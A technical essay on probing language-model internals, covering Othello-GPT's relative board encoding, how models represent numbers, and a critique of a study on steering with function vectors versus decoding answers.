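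Garg also applied the method to language models. For the coordinates of places around the world, the spelling of the name alone explained 61% of the variance, and published probes on Llama-2 explained 70% to 77% of the remainder. For users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, a classifier using only the wording of the conversation was 92% to 98% accurate. This was about as good as the published probes, so the probes' scores are little evidence that the language model has an internal model of the user.

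### Right about use, wrong about form

The original MLP probe showed that the activations contained the board, and the edits showed that the model used it. The mistake was to infer that the representation was nonlinear because the probe was. Nanda and colleagues say that their results add to the 2022 findings rather than contradict them, which is fair for the findings that a board exists and that the model uses it.

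The successful edits couldn't have revealed the mistake. The turn is fixed within a position, so changing a disc from black to white also switches it between "mine" and "yours". Gradient descent through a probe for absolute colour can therefore find an edit that works through relative colour. The edit may also change the signal for whose turn it is, but this would matter little if the later layers use only relative colour. Such interventions test whether the model uses some information about a disc's colour, which it would under either account of the encoding.

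Whether an encoding counts as linear depends on the label as well as the activations. The board is encoded nonlinearly in one sense, because no linear probe could read absolute colour well. Nanda and colleagues imagine a model that computes gravity, in which one neuron contains the square of the distance between two objects. That neuron is a nonlinear representation of distance but a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity in Newton's law.

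That freedom needs limits, or researchers could redescribe any nonlinear code as linear. For any direction in the residual stream, they could define a label as "the activation is positive along this direction", and a linear probe would read it perfectly. Relative colour is a much better explanation because it is defined by the game rather than the activations, and because adding its vectors changes the predicted moves as the rules require.

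A useful relabelling can also be hard to find. The contestant in BlueDot's puzzle looked for a product by comparing "country" with combinations of the other labelled features. The same search in Othello-GPT would have failed if the labelled features had included the turn and the absolute colours but not relative colour. Nanda found relative colour by studying neurons, then tested it with a probe.

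Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, tried to avoid probes and their labels. They trained seven language models on Othello and learned linear maps between the models' final-layer representations of the same games. The mapped representations were highly similar, which Yuan and Søgaard take as stronger evidence than probing that the models learn the board's layout. But the models were given the same moves and might match because they all represent those moves, so the similarity alone doesn't establish that they all represent the discs on the board correctly.

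### If the model also encodes the product

Othello-GPT suggests that when a nonlinear probe outperforms a linear one, researchers should look for simpler linear features. This is a good rule, but a feature that a linear probe can read may not be one of the model's basic features. The product of turn and relative colour is their XOR, up to relabelling, and language models may represent XORs along separate directions, as LLaMA-2-13B seems to do for the XOR of negation and whether the prefix is "Alice:" or "Bob:".

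After the weights within each of LLaMA's parameter matrices were shuffled, linear probes could still read the prefix and the negation separately, but on the XOR of the two they no longer beat the 75% accuracy possible from those features alone. The linearly readable XOR therefore depended on what the model had learned. It also accounted for much less of the variation in the activations than either feature. Nobody has established why it was there. It might help predict text, or it might be a by-product of other computations that treat one feature slightly differently when the other is present.

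Othello-GPT evidently does not do this with colour. If it had also encoded the absolute colour of each square along its own direction, at a readable strength, the linear probes of 2022 would have succeeded. This may be because absolute colour adds nothing to the prediction of legal moves once relative colour is available, and Nanda estimates that the relative board already takes up about 128 of the stream's 512 dimensions. The XOR finding is therefore not universal, even for features that a model computes and uses.

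If a model wrote both quantities, a linear probe would easily read absolute colour, and researchers might never look for relative colour. The probe's success wouldn't show which one later layers use. Finding that out would require edits that change one without changing the other.

An easier first check is to train a linear probe to distinguish black discs from white ones using only positions where black is to move, then test it on positions where white is to move.

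| Linearly encoded in the stream | Result when white is to move |
|---|---|
| Relative colour only | Nearly every colour reversed |
| Absolute colour only | Nearly every colour correct |
| Both, equally strongly | Close to chance |

In the last case, the probe learns to add the two signals because they agree on black's turns, but on white's turns they have opposite signs and cancel. Nanda's probe, trained on black's turns, gave the first result. It worked fairly well on white's turns after its answers were reversed, though less well in the corners of the board.

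## Numbers in language models: the right form of probe against a larger one

In Othello-GPT, changing the labels from black and white to "mine" and "yours" was enough to make a linear probe work. In a similar dispute over how language models store numbers, researchers kept the labels and changed the kind of answer the probe gives.

Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, gave LLaMA-2-7B, LLaMA-2-13B and Mistral-7B addition problems with numbers of two to ten digits. They then trained a linear regression on the residual stream h to predict the logarithm of a number n in the problem:

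log₂ n ≈ wᵀh + c

The linear probes' predictions correlated closely with the true values at every layer. An MLP probe with 256 hidden units had no clear advantage, so Zhu and colleagues concluded that the models encode values "linearly, or at least near-linearly". But at every layer, fewer than half of the linear probes' predictions fell within 1% of the true value. To explain this, Zhu and colleagues suggested that the models might use a nonlinear code or store numbers imprecisely.

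Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, blamed the probes instead. They studied input embeddings, the vectors a model looks up for each token before its first layer, in Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models. These models have a separate token for every integer from 0 to 999. With a probe built from sine waves, they could read the exact integer from the embeddings of nearly every model.

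### Four probes for a thousand numbers

Kadlčík and colleagues compared four probes on an embedding x:

- Linear: f(x) = aᵀx + b
- Log-linear: f(x) = exp(aᵀx + b) − 1
- Sinusoidal: f(x) = (W_out S)ᵀ(W_in x)
- Binary: f(x) = (W_out B)ᵀ(W_in x)

The first two probes return a single number, which the researchers rounded to the nearest integer. The other two return a score for each of a thousand integers and predict the integer with the highest score. In both of these, the trained matrix W_in compresses the embedding to 100 numbers. S is a fixed table with a column for each integer, containing the values of many sine and cosine waves at that integer. B contains the integer's binary digits instead. The trained matrix W_out converts each column into 100 numbers, and the integer's score is the dot product of those numbers with the compressed embedding.

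A model has only one embedding for the token "42", so a probe trained on it could memorise it. Kadlčík and colleagues therefore divided the thousand numbers into 20 groups, trained each probe on 19 of them and tested it on the remaining group, with all thousand integers as possible answers. The sinusoidal probe was consistently the best of the four, and the regressions did poorly. On Llama 3 1B, the sinusoidal probe was wrong only on 0, 4, 977 and 999.

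As a control, they randomly reassigned the embeddings to the numbers, and accuracy fell to zero. This makes a leak between training and test data unlikely and confirms that the probe depends on a regular pattern across the embeddings. Like other shuffled-label controls, this one provides little evidence about the probe's capacity.

OLMo 2 32B was an exception. Its embeddings showed little of the wave pattern, and the sinusoidal probe did badly on them. Yet the model got only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions wrong, so it must distinguish the numbers in some way the probe couldn't detect.

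To test whether a model uses the pattern, Kadlčík and colleagues took the four misread tokens in Llama 3 1B and adjusted their embeddings by gradient descent until the frozen probe read them correctly. The model's error rate fell from 17.6% to 13.0% on additions involving these tokens, and from 8.5% to 7.7% on multiplications. This suggests that the model benefits from embeddings that fit the pattern, though the test was small, covering only four tokens in one model.

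### From the embeddings to the residual stream

Embeddings are the representations a model starts with, whereas Zhu and colleagues had probed its inner layers. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) trained probes at every layer of six models. They used numbers in real text, including recipes, medical codes and dates, and again tested the probes on numbers held out from training. They also designed a stricter probe, in which each internal feature is a single wave with a learned frequency, phase and amplitude.

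Averaged over the models, both sinusoidal probes were more than 80% accurate at nearly every layer and more than 90% accurate at most layers. They beat the older regression probes on the same activations. Most of the weak results came from the first and last layers.

A probe trained on one middle layer usually worked on the other middle layers too. Štefánik and colleagues attribute this consistency mainly to the residual stream, which can carry a number's embedding forward. But probes transferred poorly between the first layer and the middle ones, so the middle layers don't seem to hold just an unchanged copy of the embedding.

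Results that the model has to compute are better evidence, since no input token contains them. The new probe could read products with more than 80% accuracy. When a model answered wrongly, Štefánik and colleagues also moved its activations towards a vector that the probe reads as the right answer. With the best settings, this corrected up to 30% of errors in multiplication and 42% in division, which suggests that the models' answers depend on the information the probe reads.

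The choice of probe also affected other conclusions. When a long number takes up several tokens, the sinusoidal probe could recover the second-to-last token's value from the activations at the last token with 99% accuracy, while the tuned lens reached at most about 50%. However, the two probes differ in training as well as form, because the tuned lens learns only to match the model's next-token predictions.

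### Ten digits on a circle

A small example shows how a linear regression can fail on a code that a linear classifier reads perfectly. Suppose a model stores the digits 0 to 9 at equal distances around a circle, with digit k at

x = (cos 36k°, sin 36k°)

The least-squares regression from x to the digit is 4.5 − x₁ − 3.08x₂. Its outputs are:

| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
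| Regression | 3.5 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 7.1 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 5.5 |

The regression explains 63% of the variance, but after rounding it gets only the digit 4 right, because its output of 3.5 rounds up. No other weights would solve the problem, because a linear function's outputs at two opposite points on the circle have the same sum for every such pair. The opposite digits 0 and 5 add up to 5, while 1 and 6 add up to 7.

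A ten-way linear classifier has no such difficulty. It gives each digit its own direction, the one pointing to that digit's place on the circle, and computes

sₖ(x) = x₁ cos 36k° + x₂ sin 36k°

The correct digit scores 1, its two neighbours score 0.81, and the rest score less. Choosing the highest score therefore always gives the right digit.

A linear probe cannot separate odd digits from even ones on the same circle. The five even digits average to the centre of the circle, as do the five odd digits, so by the *LEACE* theorem no linear predictor can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess. The best line classifies only six of the ten digits correctly, while an MLP probe can classify all ten.

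If a model instead stored the integers 0 to 999 evenly along a line, the results would be reversed. The table's limits for the line follow from a proof in *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026).

| Linear readout | Ten digits on a circle | 0 to 999 on a line |
|---|---|---|
| Regression to the number | 10% correct | 100% correct |
| Ten-way classifier for the last digit | 100% correct | At most 10.9% correct |
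| Odd or even | At most 60% correct | At most 50.1% correct |

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, ran nearly the same comparison on a real model. They asked Gemma 2 2B to add two three-digit numbers and probed the residual stream at the equals sign for the first digit of the model's answer. A linear regression did poorly at every layer. A ten-way logistic regression, a circular probe and an MLP probe with 512 hidden units all reached about 92% accuracy in the last few layers. The circular probe projects the activations onto a plane and reads the digit from the angle.

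The MLP's hidden layer gave no improvement over the ten-way linear classifier with the same activations and labels. The MLP would have done much better than the regression, but only because it had ten outputs instead of one.

Sun and colleagues also checked whether their probes were doing the addition themselves. At layer 5, MLP probes could already read the digits of both operands with 88% to 100% accuracy, but probes for the correct sum succeeded only in much deeper layers. The probes had apparently not learned to add from their 560 training examples.

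### The sine waves act on the labels

The sinusoidal probe belongs with the ten-way classifier in this example. If Sᵢ is the column of S for integer i, the integer's score is

sᵢ(x) = (W_out Sᵢ)ᵀ W_in x = vᵢᵀx, where vᵢ = W_inᵀ W_out Sᵢ

After training, vᵢ is a fixed vector, so the score is a weighted sum of the activations. The sine waves are functions of the integer i and do not depend on x. The only nonlinear step is choosing the highest score, as every linear classifier with more than two classes does. The same is true of the stricter probe of Štefánik and colleagues, which learns its waves but still applies them only to the labels.

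The waves link the thousand directions, so the sinusoidal probe can calculate the direction for a number missing from its training data. An ordinary classifier would learn each direction separately and have none for that number. The probe's built-in assumption that the directions follow waves is called an inductive bias.

Linear readability alone would mean little for the embeddings. For any thousand distinct vectors eᵢ, even random ones, the linear scores

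sᵢ(x) = eᵢᵀx − ½‖eᵢ‖²

are highest for the right integer whenever x is one of the vectors. The real finding is that directions learned from 950 numbers predict the directions of the other 50.

The papers use the word "linear" inconsistently. Kadlčík and colleagues call the sinusoidal and binary probes "linear classifiers", but also write that the sinusoidal probe's success contradicts the finding that models encode numbers linearly. That success contradicts only the narrower claim that a number's exact value lies along a single direction. Sun and colleagues introduce logistic regression as a variant of the linear probe, but seem to count it among the "non-linear probes" in one caption.

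In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) found circles of digits in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Their probe fits two linear regressions, one to the cosine of the digit's angle and one to the sine, then computes the angle and chooses the nearest digit. This is equivalent to choosing the highest of ten linear scores, although they call the circles nonlinear representations.

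A failed regression is therefore not evidence of a nonlinear code. Zhu and colleagues' MLP probe didn't improve on their linear one, but this doesn't show that the models store numbers imprecisely, either. Both probes predicted a number's logarithm, which changes by only 0.00025 between 5,678 and 5,679, so learning the last digits would barely have reduced the MLP's loss, whatever its capacity.

Their own intervention also tests rough size. Adding the probe's direction to six consecutive layers of Mistral-7B made the model output a larger sum in 73% of cases, but any larger number counted as a success. In one example, the answer to 2936 + 3519 changed from 6455 to 12515. Models may well store an approximate magnitude along one direction and the exact digits along others.

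### The cost of a wrong guess

A structured probe can succeed with few examples and little capacity, but only if the researcher guesses the structure correctly. Levy and Geva tested probes that read each digit of a number as a position on a circle, using numbers up to 2,000 written in many bases. In base 10, the probes got every digit right for 91% of numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. In most other bases, accuracy was no higher than 20%, and a probe that used a single circle for the whole number was right less than 1% of the time. A researcher who had tried only the single circle might have concluded that the models did not encode the exact number.

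Levy and Geva's edits give some evidence that Llama 3 8B uses the base-10 circles. They moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should add or subtract 5. The model then output exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases, compared with 0.1% for a random replacement, and came close in about half. Since most edits failed to produce the exact number, the model may also store numbers in other ways.

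A single circle of ten digits doesn't fully describe how these models represent numbers. Fu and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the number embeddings of eight pretrained models, and the classifiers could tell odd from even almost perfectly, which would be impossible if the embeddings contained only that circle. The embeddings contain waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10. The wave with a period of 2 is positive for even numbers and negative for odd ones, so parity has its own axis.

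Linear classifiers predicting a number's remainder after division by 7 were near chance in seven of the eight models, including the 1B Llama model. But the sinusoidal probe had identified 996 of the 1,000 integers from that model's embeddings, and an integer determines its remainder. So the embeddings contain the remainder, even though a seven-way linear classifier can't learn to read it for new numbers.

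Wave patterns in the embeddings are not a reliable guide to the right probe either. Fu and colleagues trained an LSTM, a kind of recurrent network, on the same text as a transformer. The LSTM's embeddings had a stronger wave with a period of 10, but linear classifiers for the last digit did no better than chance on them. The strength of the wave depends on how far apart the average embeddings for the ten last digits are, not on how widely the numbers sharing a last digit are scattered. In the LSTM, the numbers were scattered so widely that the groups for different last digits overlapped.

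A structured probe can also introduce errors. Štefánik and colleagues trained their stricter probe on six days of the week and tested it on the seventh, leaving out each day in turn. In all six models, it identified six of the seven days, and in a similar test 11 of the 12 months. It always missed the first item, whether the list began with Monday or was reversed to begin with Sunday. The probe labels the first position zero, and the error therefore came from that position rather than from how the models represent Monday.

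Even when a structured probe succeeds, its assumed shape may not be the best description. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, fitted several shapes to activations from three models doing addition and multiplication. A plain circle was the best fit in only 4 of 1,457 cases. The best fit was usually a ribbon, a helix whose radius changes with the number. Curved number codes also occur outside arithmetic. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) describes one for the character counts that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to decide where to break a line.

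The shape may also belong to a quantity other than the labeled one. The last digit of 23 × 17 depends only on 3 × 7, so a probe for that digit may be reading the product of the two last digits. Kumar and colleagues removed the directions of such related quantities and fitted the shapes again. In 81% of 1,330 cases, the evidence for the shape didn't increase after the removal, which they took to mean that the shape came from a related quantity. Only 46 cases passed all their tests, which included checking whether the model's output depended on the shape.

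A probe's failure is more convincing when probes of other forms also fail and there is a reason to expect failure. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, trained small transformers on three-digit addition, with the last digit written first. When a model had to write the sum as a single token, linear probes at the equals sign could read all three digits by the last layer. When it wrote one digit at a time, they could read only the digit it was about to write, and the other two stayed near chance at every layer. MLP and circular probes gave the same overall results. The operands determine all three digits, so an unrestricted decoder could work them out. But training never rewarded the models that wrote one digit at a time for computing later digits early, so they probably hadn't computed them yet.

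## Function vectors: answers found only by an MLP probe, and answers no tested decoder found

Adding one vector to the residual stream can make a language model give correct answers that decoders couldn't read from the stream beforehand. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) tested six models on 12 simple tasks and found ten task-model combinations where steering worked although the logit lens found no answer at any layer. An MLP probe then found the answer in five of these. Nadaf concludes that the models encode those five answers nonlinearly, and that steering works in the other five without decodable information. Both conclusions are doubtful, mainly because the study never trained an ordinary linear probe.

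### Vectors that carry a task

Language models can pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Given "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", a model can produce the opposite of "clean". In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) found that a few attention heads carry a summary of the task to the last token. To find these heads, they ran the model on prompts with shuffled answers, replaced one head's output with its average from correct prompts, and measured how much the right answer's probability rose. The function vector for a task is the sum of the average outputs of the most influential heads.

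Todd and colleagues then added the vector to the last token's residual stream in prompts without examples. Across six tasks, this raised GPT-J's average accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5% and the largest Llama 2 model's from 8.2% to 83.8%. The figures cover only questions that each model could answer when given ten examples.

A function vector is the same for every input, so the vector for capitals can't itself specify Paris for France and Rome for Italy. The model has to combine that vector with information about the country. The vectors lost most of their effect when added in late layers, presumably because too few layers remained for that computation.

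When Todd and colleagues decoded the vectors with the output matrix, the vector for capitals produced the names of assorted capitals, but the one for English–French translation produced nonsense. They also built new vectors to match the top 100 tokens of the originals. For opposites, the new vector reached 4.8% accuracy, compared with 48.2% for the original.

Nadaf used a simpler recipe. The vector is the difference between the average activations at the last token with and without examples:

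v = mean(h with five examples) − mean(h with none)

h′ = h + αv

Each average covers 15 prompts, and the strength α ranges from 0.5 to 5. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, each in a base version and an "instruct" version trained further to follow instructions. Every task had eight templates, such as "The capital of {X} is". The twelve tasks and six models give 72 cells, one for each task and model.

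### Three decoders on 72 cells

All three decoders read the last token's residual stream in prompts without examples or the added vector. Nadaf applied the logit lens first and counted it as successful if, at some layer, its ten top-ranked tokens included the start of the right answer in at least 10% of cases.

The second decoder was a restricted tuned lens:

T(h) = (1 + δ) ⊙ h + c

The symbol ⊙ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication. This lens can rescale and shift each coordinate, but unlike the tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues, it can't mix coordinates. Nadaf trained it to predict the final layer's activations, then applied the model's output matrix.

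The third decoder was an MLP probe with 1,024 hidden units and an output for every token in the vocabulary. Nadaf trained a separate probe for each task at every second layer, using four fifths of the input words for training and the rest for testing, so no test word appeared in training under any template. Nadaf also trained a control probe on labels shuffled among the words. To pass, the real probe needed a top-ten score of at least 0.10 and a selectivity (its score minus the control's) of at least 0.05.

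| First decoder to succeed | Cells |
|---|---|
| Logit lens | 61 |
| Tuned lens | 1 |
| MLP probe | 5 |
| None | 5 |

The MLP probe decoded the answer in five of the ten cells where steering worked but the logit lens failed. Four of these are among the table's five MLP-only cells. The other is first letters on Llama instruct, which the tuned lens also decoded. The table's remaining MLP-only cell is capitalisation on base Mistral, where steering failed.

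The next table gives the ten steerable cells. "Category" is the task of naming a word's category, such as "animal" for "dog". The accuracies before and after adding the vector are averages over templates.

| Cell | Model's accuracy | Logit lens | MLP probe | Shuffled labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama base, capital | 0.08 → 0.67 | 0.056 | 0.396 | 0.125 | +0.27 |
| Llama base, category | 0.04 → 0.09 | 0.023 | 0.441 | 0.184 | +0.26 |
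| Llama instruct, first letter | 0.27 → 0.78 | 0.047 | 0.493 | 0.309 | +0.18 |
| Gemma instruct, first letter | 0.41 → 0.75 | 0.081 | 0.912 | 0.346 | +0.57 |
| Mistral instruct, capital | 0.02 → 0.27 | 0.056 | 0.118 | 0.007 | +0.11 |
| Llama base, first letter | 0.17 → 0.36 | 0.000 | 0.331 | 0.309 | +0.02 |
| Llama base, colour | 0.03 → 0.36 | 0.024 | 0.824 | 0.882 | −0.06 |
| Gemma instruct, colour | 0.06 → 0.58 | 0.059 | 0.882 | 0.934 | −0.05 |
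| Mistral instruct, colour | 0.02 → 0.69 | 0.071 | 0.882 | 0.985 | −0.10 |
| Mistral instruct, synonym | 0.09 → 0.37 | 0.091 | 0.049 | 0.042 | +0.01 |

Nadaf had expected the opposite pattern, answers that the lens can read but steering can't produce, and reports only three such cells. The imbalance depends on the scoring. The paper defines a steerable cell as one with an average accuracy above 0.10, but its counts match those given by the best template's accuracy. With average accuracy, the cells that are steerable but not readable fall from ten to nine, losing Llama's category cell, and those that are readable but not steerable rise from three to eight.

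### The missing linear probe

The MLP probe is trained on the task's labels and the logit lens isn't, so training alone may explain the five successes. A linear probe trained on the same activations would test this, but the paper's description of its decoders, including the appendix on the MLP probe, doesn't mention one. Without that test, the successes don't show that the models encode the answers nonlinearly.

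The restricted tuned lens doesn't fill the gap. It is a weaker decoder than a lens that can rotate the activations, so its failure rules out less. Nadaf mistakenly argues that its failure is the stronger negative result. The paper also describes the hidden answers as lying in a subspace orthogonal to the output matrix. In Llama, almost certainly no direction is orthogonal to every row of that matrix, because its roughly 128,000 rows should span all 4,096 dimensions.

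Other studies suggest that a linear probe would have had a good chance. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023) approximated the step from a subject to its answer with a linear map plus a constant. For almost half of the relations tested, the map reproduced the model's answers more than 60% of the time. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (Xia, 2025) found that a linear map without the constant works nearly as well for relations between word forms, such as a verb and its past tense.

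*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) gives a recipe that would suit Nadaf's data. It trains a linear map of rank 512, plus a constant, to turn a subject's hidden state s into the output matrix's row for the answer:

minimise 1 − cos(Ws + c, U_answer)

The map can produce answers that never occurred in training, because the model's output matrix has a row for each of them. On held-out subjects, the average reciprocal rank of the right token at the best layer ranged from 0.44 for films to 0.69 for people. The reciprocal rank is 1 for a token in first place and 0.5 for one in second. The test included only facts that the model recalled correctly.

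The probes in this study and the 2023 one read the subject's representation, while Nadaf's read the last token of the prompt. A capital could be easy to decode at the country's name but missing from the last token.

### The lens and the steering score can disagree about the same output

At the last layer, the logit lens reproduces the model's output, so its score there is how often the expected token is among the model's ten most likely next tokens. But without an added vector, base Llama gave the right first letter 17% of the time, while the expected token was never in the lens's top ten at any layer. For Gemma instruct, the figures were 41% and 8.1%.

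The conflict is greater after steering. With the best template, the vector made base Llama name the right capital 88% of the time. When Nadaf applied the lens to the steered activations, the expected token was in the top ten no more than 7.8% of the time at any later layer. Nadaf takes this to mean that the vector works through channels the lens doesn't detect, such as changes in attention. That could be true of the middle layers, but the model computes its output from the last layer's stream.

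The two scores probably measure different things. Steering counts as successful if the answer appears anywhere in the first five generated tokens (three for letters), while the lens is scored only on the next token. For letters, the lens is scored on a token such as "A" with no space before it, although a model continuing a sentence would often produce the version with a space. The steering score for letters is also lenient. If it ignores case, as the paper's special rule for the capitalisation task implies, a model would pass by repeating the input word.

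This could explain the study's most striking result. On Gemma instruct, the MLP probe had the right letter in its top ten 91.2% of the time, compared with 8.1% for the lens and 34.6% for the shuffled-label probe. The gap between the MLP probe and the shuffled-label probe is large enough to show that the stream contains information about the first letter. But a trained probe learns to output whichever version of the token the researcher used as a label, while the lens is limited to the version the model favors. A trained linear probe would have the same advantage.

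### What ten guesses can show

Object colours failed the control on all six models, and three of those six cases are among the ten cells. The MLP probes scored between 0.824 and 0.882, and the shuffled-label probes scored between 0.882 and 0.985. The labels include only about eight colours, so a probe allowed ten guesses can list them all without using the activations.

As Nadaf says, the control prevented six false positives. But the paper then presents the colour cells as the strongest evidence that steering works without decodable information. A probe can pass the colour test by listing every colour, so the test can't show whether the activations identify the right one. Scoring only the top guess would be a better test. The lens has the same problem, and Nadaf applied no shuffled-label control to it. A model that predicts some colour word, without identifying which, may rank most colours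 highly.

The other two negative results are also weak. Base Llama's first-letter probe scored 0.331 against 0.309, a difference of three test activations out of 136. The probe was badly suited to synonyms because it learns a separate set of output weights for each token. It can therefore hardly ever predict an answer that never appeared as a training label, and most words have their own synonyms.

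The MLP probe fails in the same way on answers that are clearly present. On Gemma instruct, the logit lens had the right plural in its top ten 90% of the time, and the probe never did. For past tenses on both Mistral models, the lens scored 100% and the probe scored zero. Because the probe misses answers that the lens can read, its failure to find an answer is poor evidence that the answer is absent.

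The same limitation casts doubt on the result for capitals on base Llama, where the probe did best at layer 2, and on Nadaf's inference that the stream contains the capitals almost from the start. Almost all the probe's correct answers must have been for countries whose capital starts with the same token as some training answer, such as a common first syllable. The probe may have learned to guess those syllables from the country's name or region.

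The shuffled labels also reveal less here than in Hewitt and Liang's control task, which detects memorised words. Every test word in Nadaf's split is new, so the control score measures only how well a probe does by predicting common labels. It may not measure even that, because Nadaf describes the control both as a shuffle of the existing labels and as a uniform draw from the set of labels. A uniform draw would make common labels rarer, which could create selectivity on a task like category, where a few answers probably recur often.

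### Millions of weights and eighteen countries

On Llama, each MLP probe has about 4.2 million weights in its first layer and 131.5 million in its second, roughly 136 million in total. The total is about 38 million for Mistral and 266 million for Gemma, and most of the difference comes from vocabulary size. The capitals task has 576 training activations, from 72 countries in eight templates.

Most of the weights in the MLP probe's second layer belong to tokens that are never the right answer. Without those weights, the probe still has about 4.3 million, while a linear probe for the same labels would need fewer than 300,000. Of the 591 MLP probes that had the right answer in their top ten for at least 95% of training examples, 426 had it there for fewer than 10% of test examples.

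Nadaf also trained the probes very briefly, for 30 passes over the data with one weight update per pass, and used the same settings for every probe. More updates or stronger regularisation might have changed the results in either direction.

The tasks have between 60 and 95 word pairs, so the test sets have only 12 to 19 words. Decoding one word correctly in all eight templates adds 0.05 to 0.08 to the probe's score, enough to put a cell over the selectivity threshold. On Mistral instruct, the MLP probe scored 0.118 for capitals, or 17 of 144 test activations, while the shuffled-label probe got one of 144. Correct answers for as few as three of the 18 test countries could have produced the MLP probe's score.

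Choosing the best layer adds to the uncertainty. Nadaf tested 16 layers on Llama and Mistral and 21 on Gemma, selected the layer where the real probe had the highest test score, and compared it with the shuffled-label probe at that layer. The search therefore favors only the real probe's score. Noise alone is unlikely to explain a selectivity of 0.57, but it could easily explain 0.11.

### Answers that appear only after steering

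Even a perfect decoder might have failed in some of these cells, because the decoders read activations from before the vector was added. A model that names 8% of capitals without the vector and 67% with it may compute most of the answers only after the vector is added.

This can happen without any nonlinear encoding. Suppose, for example, that the stream contains x, which is +1 or −1 depending on the input, and t, which is 0 normally and 1 after steering. A later unit computes ReLU(x + t − 1), and only this unit affects the output.

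| x | t | Output |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 |
| +1 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 |

Without steering, the output is the same for both inputs, so the logit lens does not recover x at any layer. Steering makes the outputs differ. A linear probe could recover x throughout, so steering can work where the logit lens fails even if x has the simplest possible linear encoding.

In a real model, the last token might not contain the relevant fact until the vector makes attention heads copy it from an earlier token. Because the prompt still determines the answer, "invisible to every decoder" can apply only to the three decoders Nadaf tried.

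Function vectors also contain information that decoders for answers are not designed to detect. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extracted vectors for the same concept from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts and found them nearly orthogonal. In one test on Llama 3.1 70B, a vector for opposites taken from multiple-choice prompts mainly raised the probability of an opening bracket, by 53 percentage points.

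Opiełka and colleagues ranked attention heads by their effect on the answer and, separately, by how consistently their outputs reflected the concept across formats. The top 20 heads in the two rankings were mostly different, with at most four in common in any of the four models. Vectors built from the most consistent heads changed the answers less than vectors built from the heads with the largest effect, but worked more reliably across formats and languages.

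Decoding can also succeed where steering fails. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) studied errors by medical language models and found essentially no correlation (−0.002) between a probe's confidence about a case and the effect of steering on that case.

### The probe gap as a guide to steering

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* appears to contradict Nadaf, because in its experiments steering rarely works unless the logit lens can read the answer. The paper compares the lens with an MLP that corrects the stream before the model's frozen output matrix reads it:

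ŷ = U · Norm(h + f(h))

The function f has 512 hidden units and about 2.4 million weights on Gemma-2-2B. As in the linear recipe above, the frozen matrix U has a row for every possible answer, so this design avoids the main weakness of Nadaf's probe.

On geography questions, the best top-1 accuracy was 1.000 for the MLP and 0.280 for the lens, a probe gap of 0.72. On sequences such as the days of the week, the MLP reached 0.91 at layer 5, while the lens stayed at zero until layer 18. The paper attributes such gaps to nonlinear encoding but describes no shuffled-label control.

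A linear correction closed much of the gap for geography. At layer 22, a tuned lens trained on ordinary text, without the task's labels, raised accuracy from 0.260 to 0.698.

The paper also reports that logistic regression separated prompts with a chosen answer from the others with over 93% accuracy at every layer. This is weaker evidence of linear encoding than the accuracy suggests. In the sequence task, only 10 of 433 prompts had the chosen answer, "November", so a classifier that always predicted "no" would be 98% accurate.

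The lens did well at its intended purpose. In five models, its best accuracy predicted the largest steering effect across 23 or 24 concepts with two possible answers, with a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91. Part of this correlation comes from concepts where both numbers are close to zero. Among concepts with a lens accuracy above 0.1, the correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, with the lower values on two of the smaller models.

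The conflict with Nadaf largely disappears once the vectors are compared. This study steers towards one particular answer:

d = mean(h when the answer is the target) − mean(h when it is another)

Adding the difference between "Paris" and "London" prompts at layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B made the model place Big Ben in Paris, but doing the same at the middle layer had no effect. Such a vector works best when it points along the target's row in the output matrix, which is close to what the lens measures. A function vector instead sets a task that later layers must carry out. On base Llama, the best layer for adding the capitals vector was on average between 6 and 7 of 32, long before we would expect the lens to read a capital.

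Lens accuracy is thus a sensible guide for vectors that push towards an answer but a poor one for vectors that set a task. It can mislead even for the first kind. For odd and even numbers on Gemma-2-2B, the lens was 26.5% accurate, but steering raised the target's probability by only 0.006 because the difference vector didn't point towards the word "odd".

### Runs that would settle the ten cells

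The easiest check is to record the first token that each steered model actually produces, then search for that token in the lens output, with or without a leading space. The lens's last-layer score should agree with the model's output. This check might remove some of the ten cells.

For the rest, the essential experiment is to train a linear probe on the same activations, labels and splits as the MLP probe. Training each probe both as an ordinary classifier and as a map into the output matrix's rows would show whether it can also name answers not seen in training. Plurals and past tenses would test whether the decoders can find answers known to be present.

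Holding out each word in turn would test all 90 countries instead of 18. The layer should be chosen using words outside the test set, and the shuffled-label probe should have the same choice of layers. For colours and letters, only the top guess should count. Repeating the shuffle many times would show how large a selectivity arises by chance.

All of the decoders should then read the steered activations too, again with separate words for training and testing.

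| Before steering | After steering | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe succeeds | Either result | The stream contained the answer in linear form, and the lens missed it |
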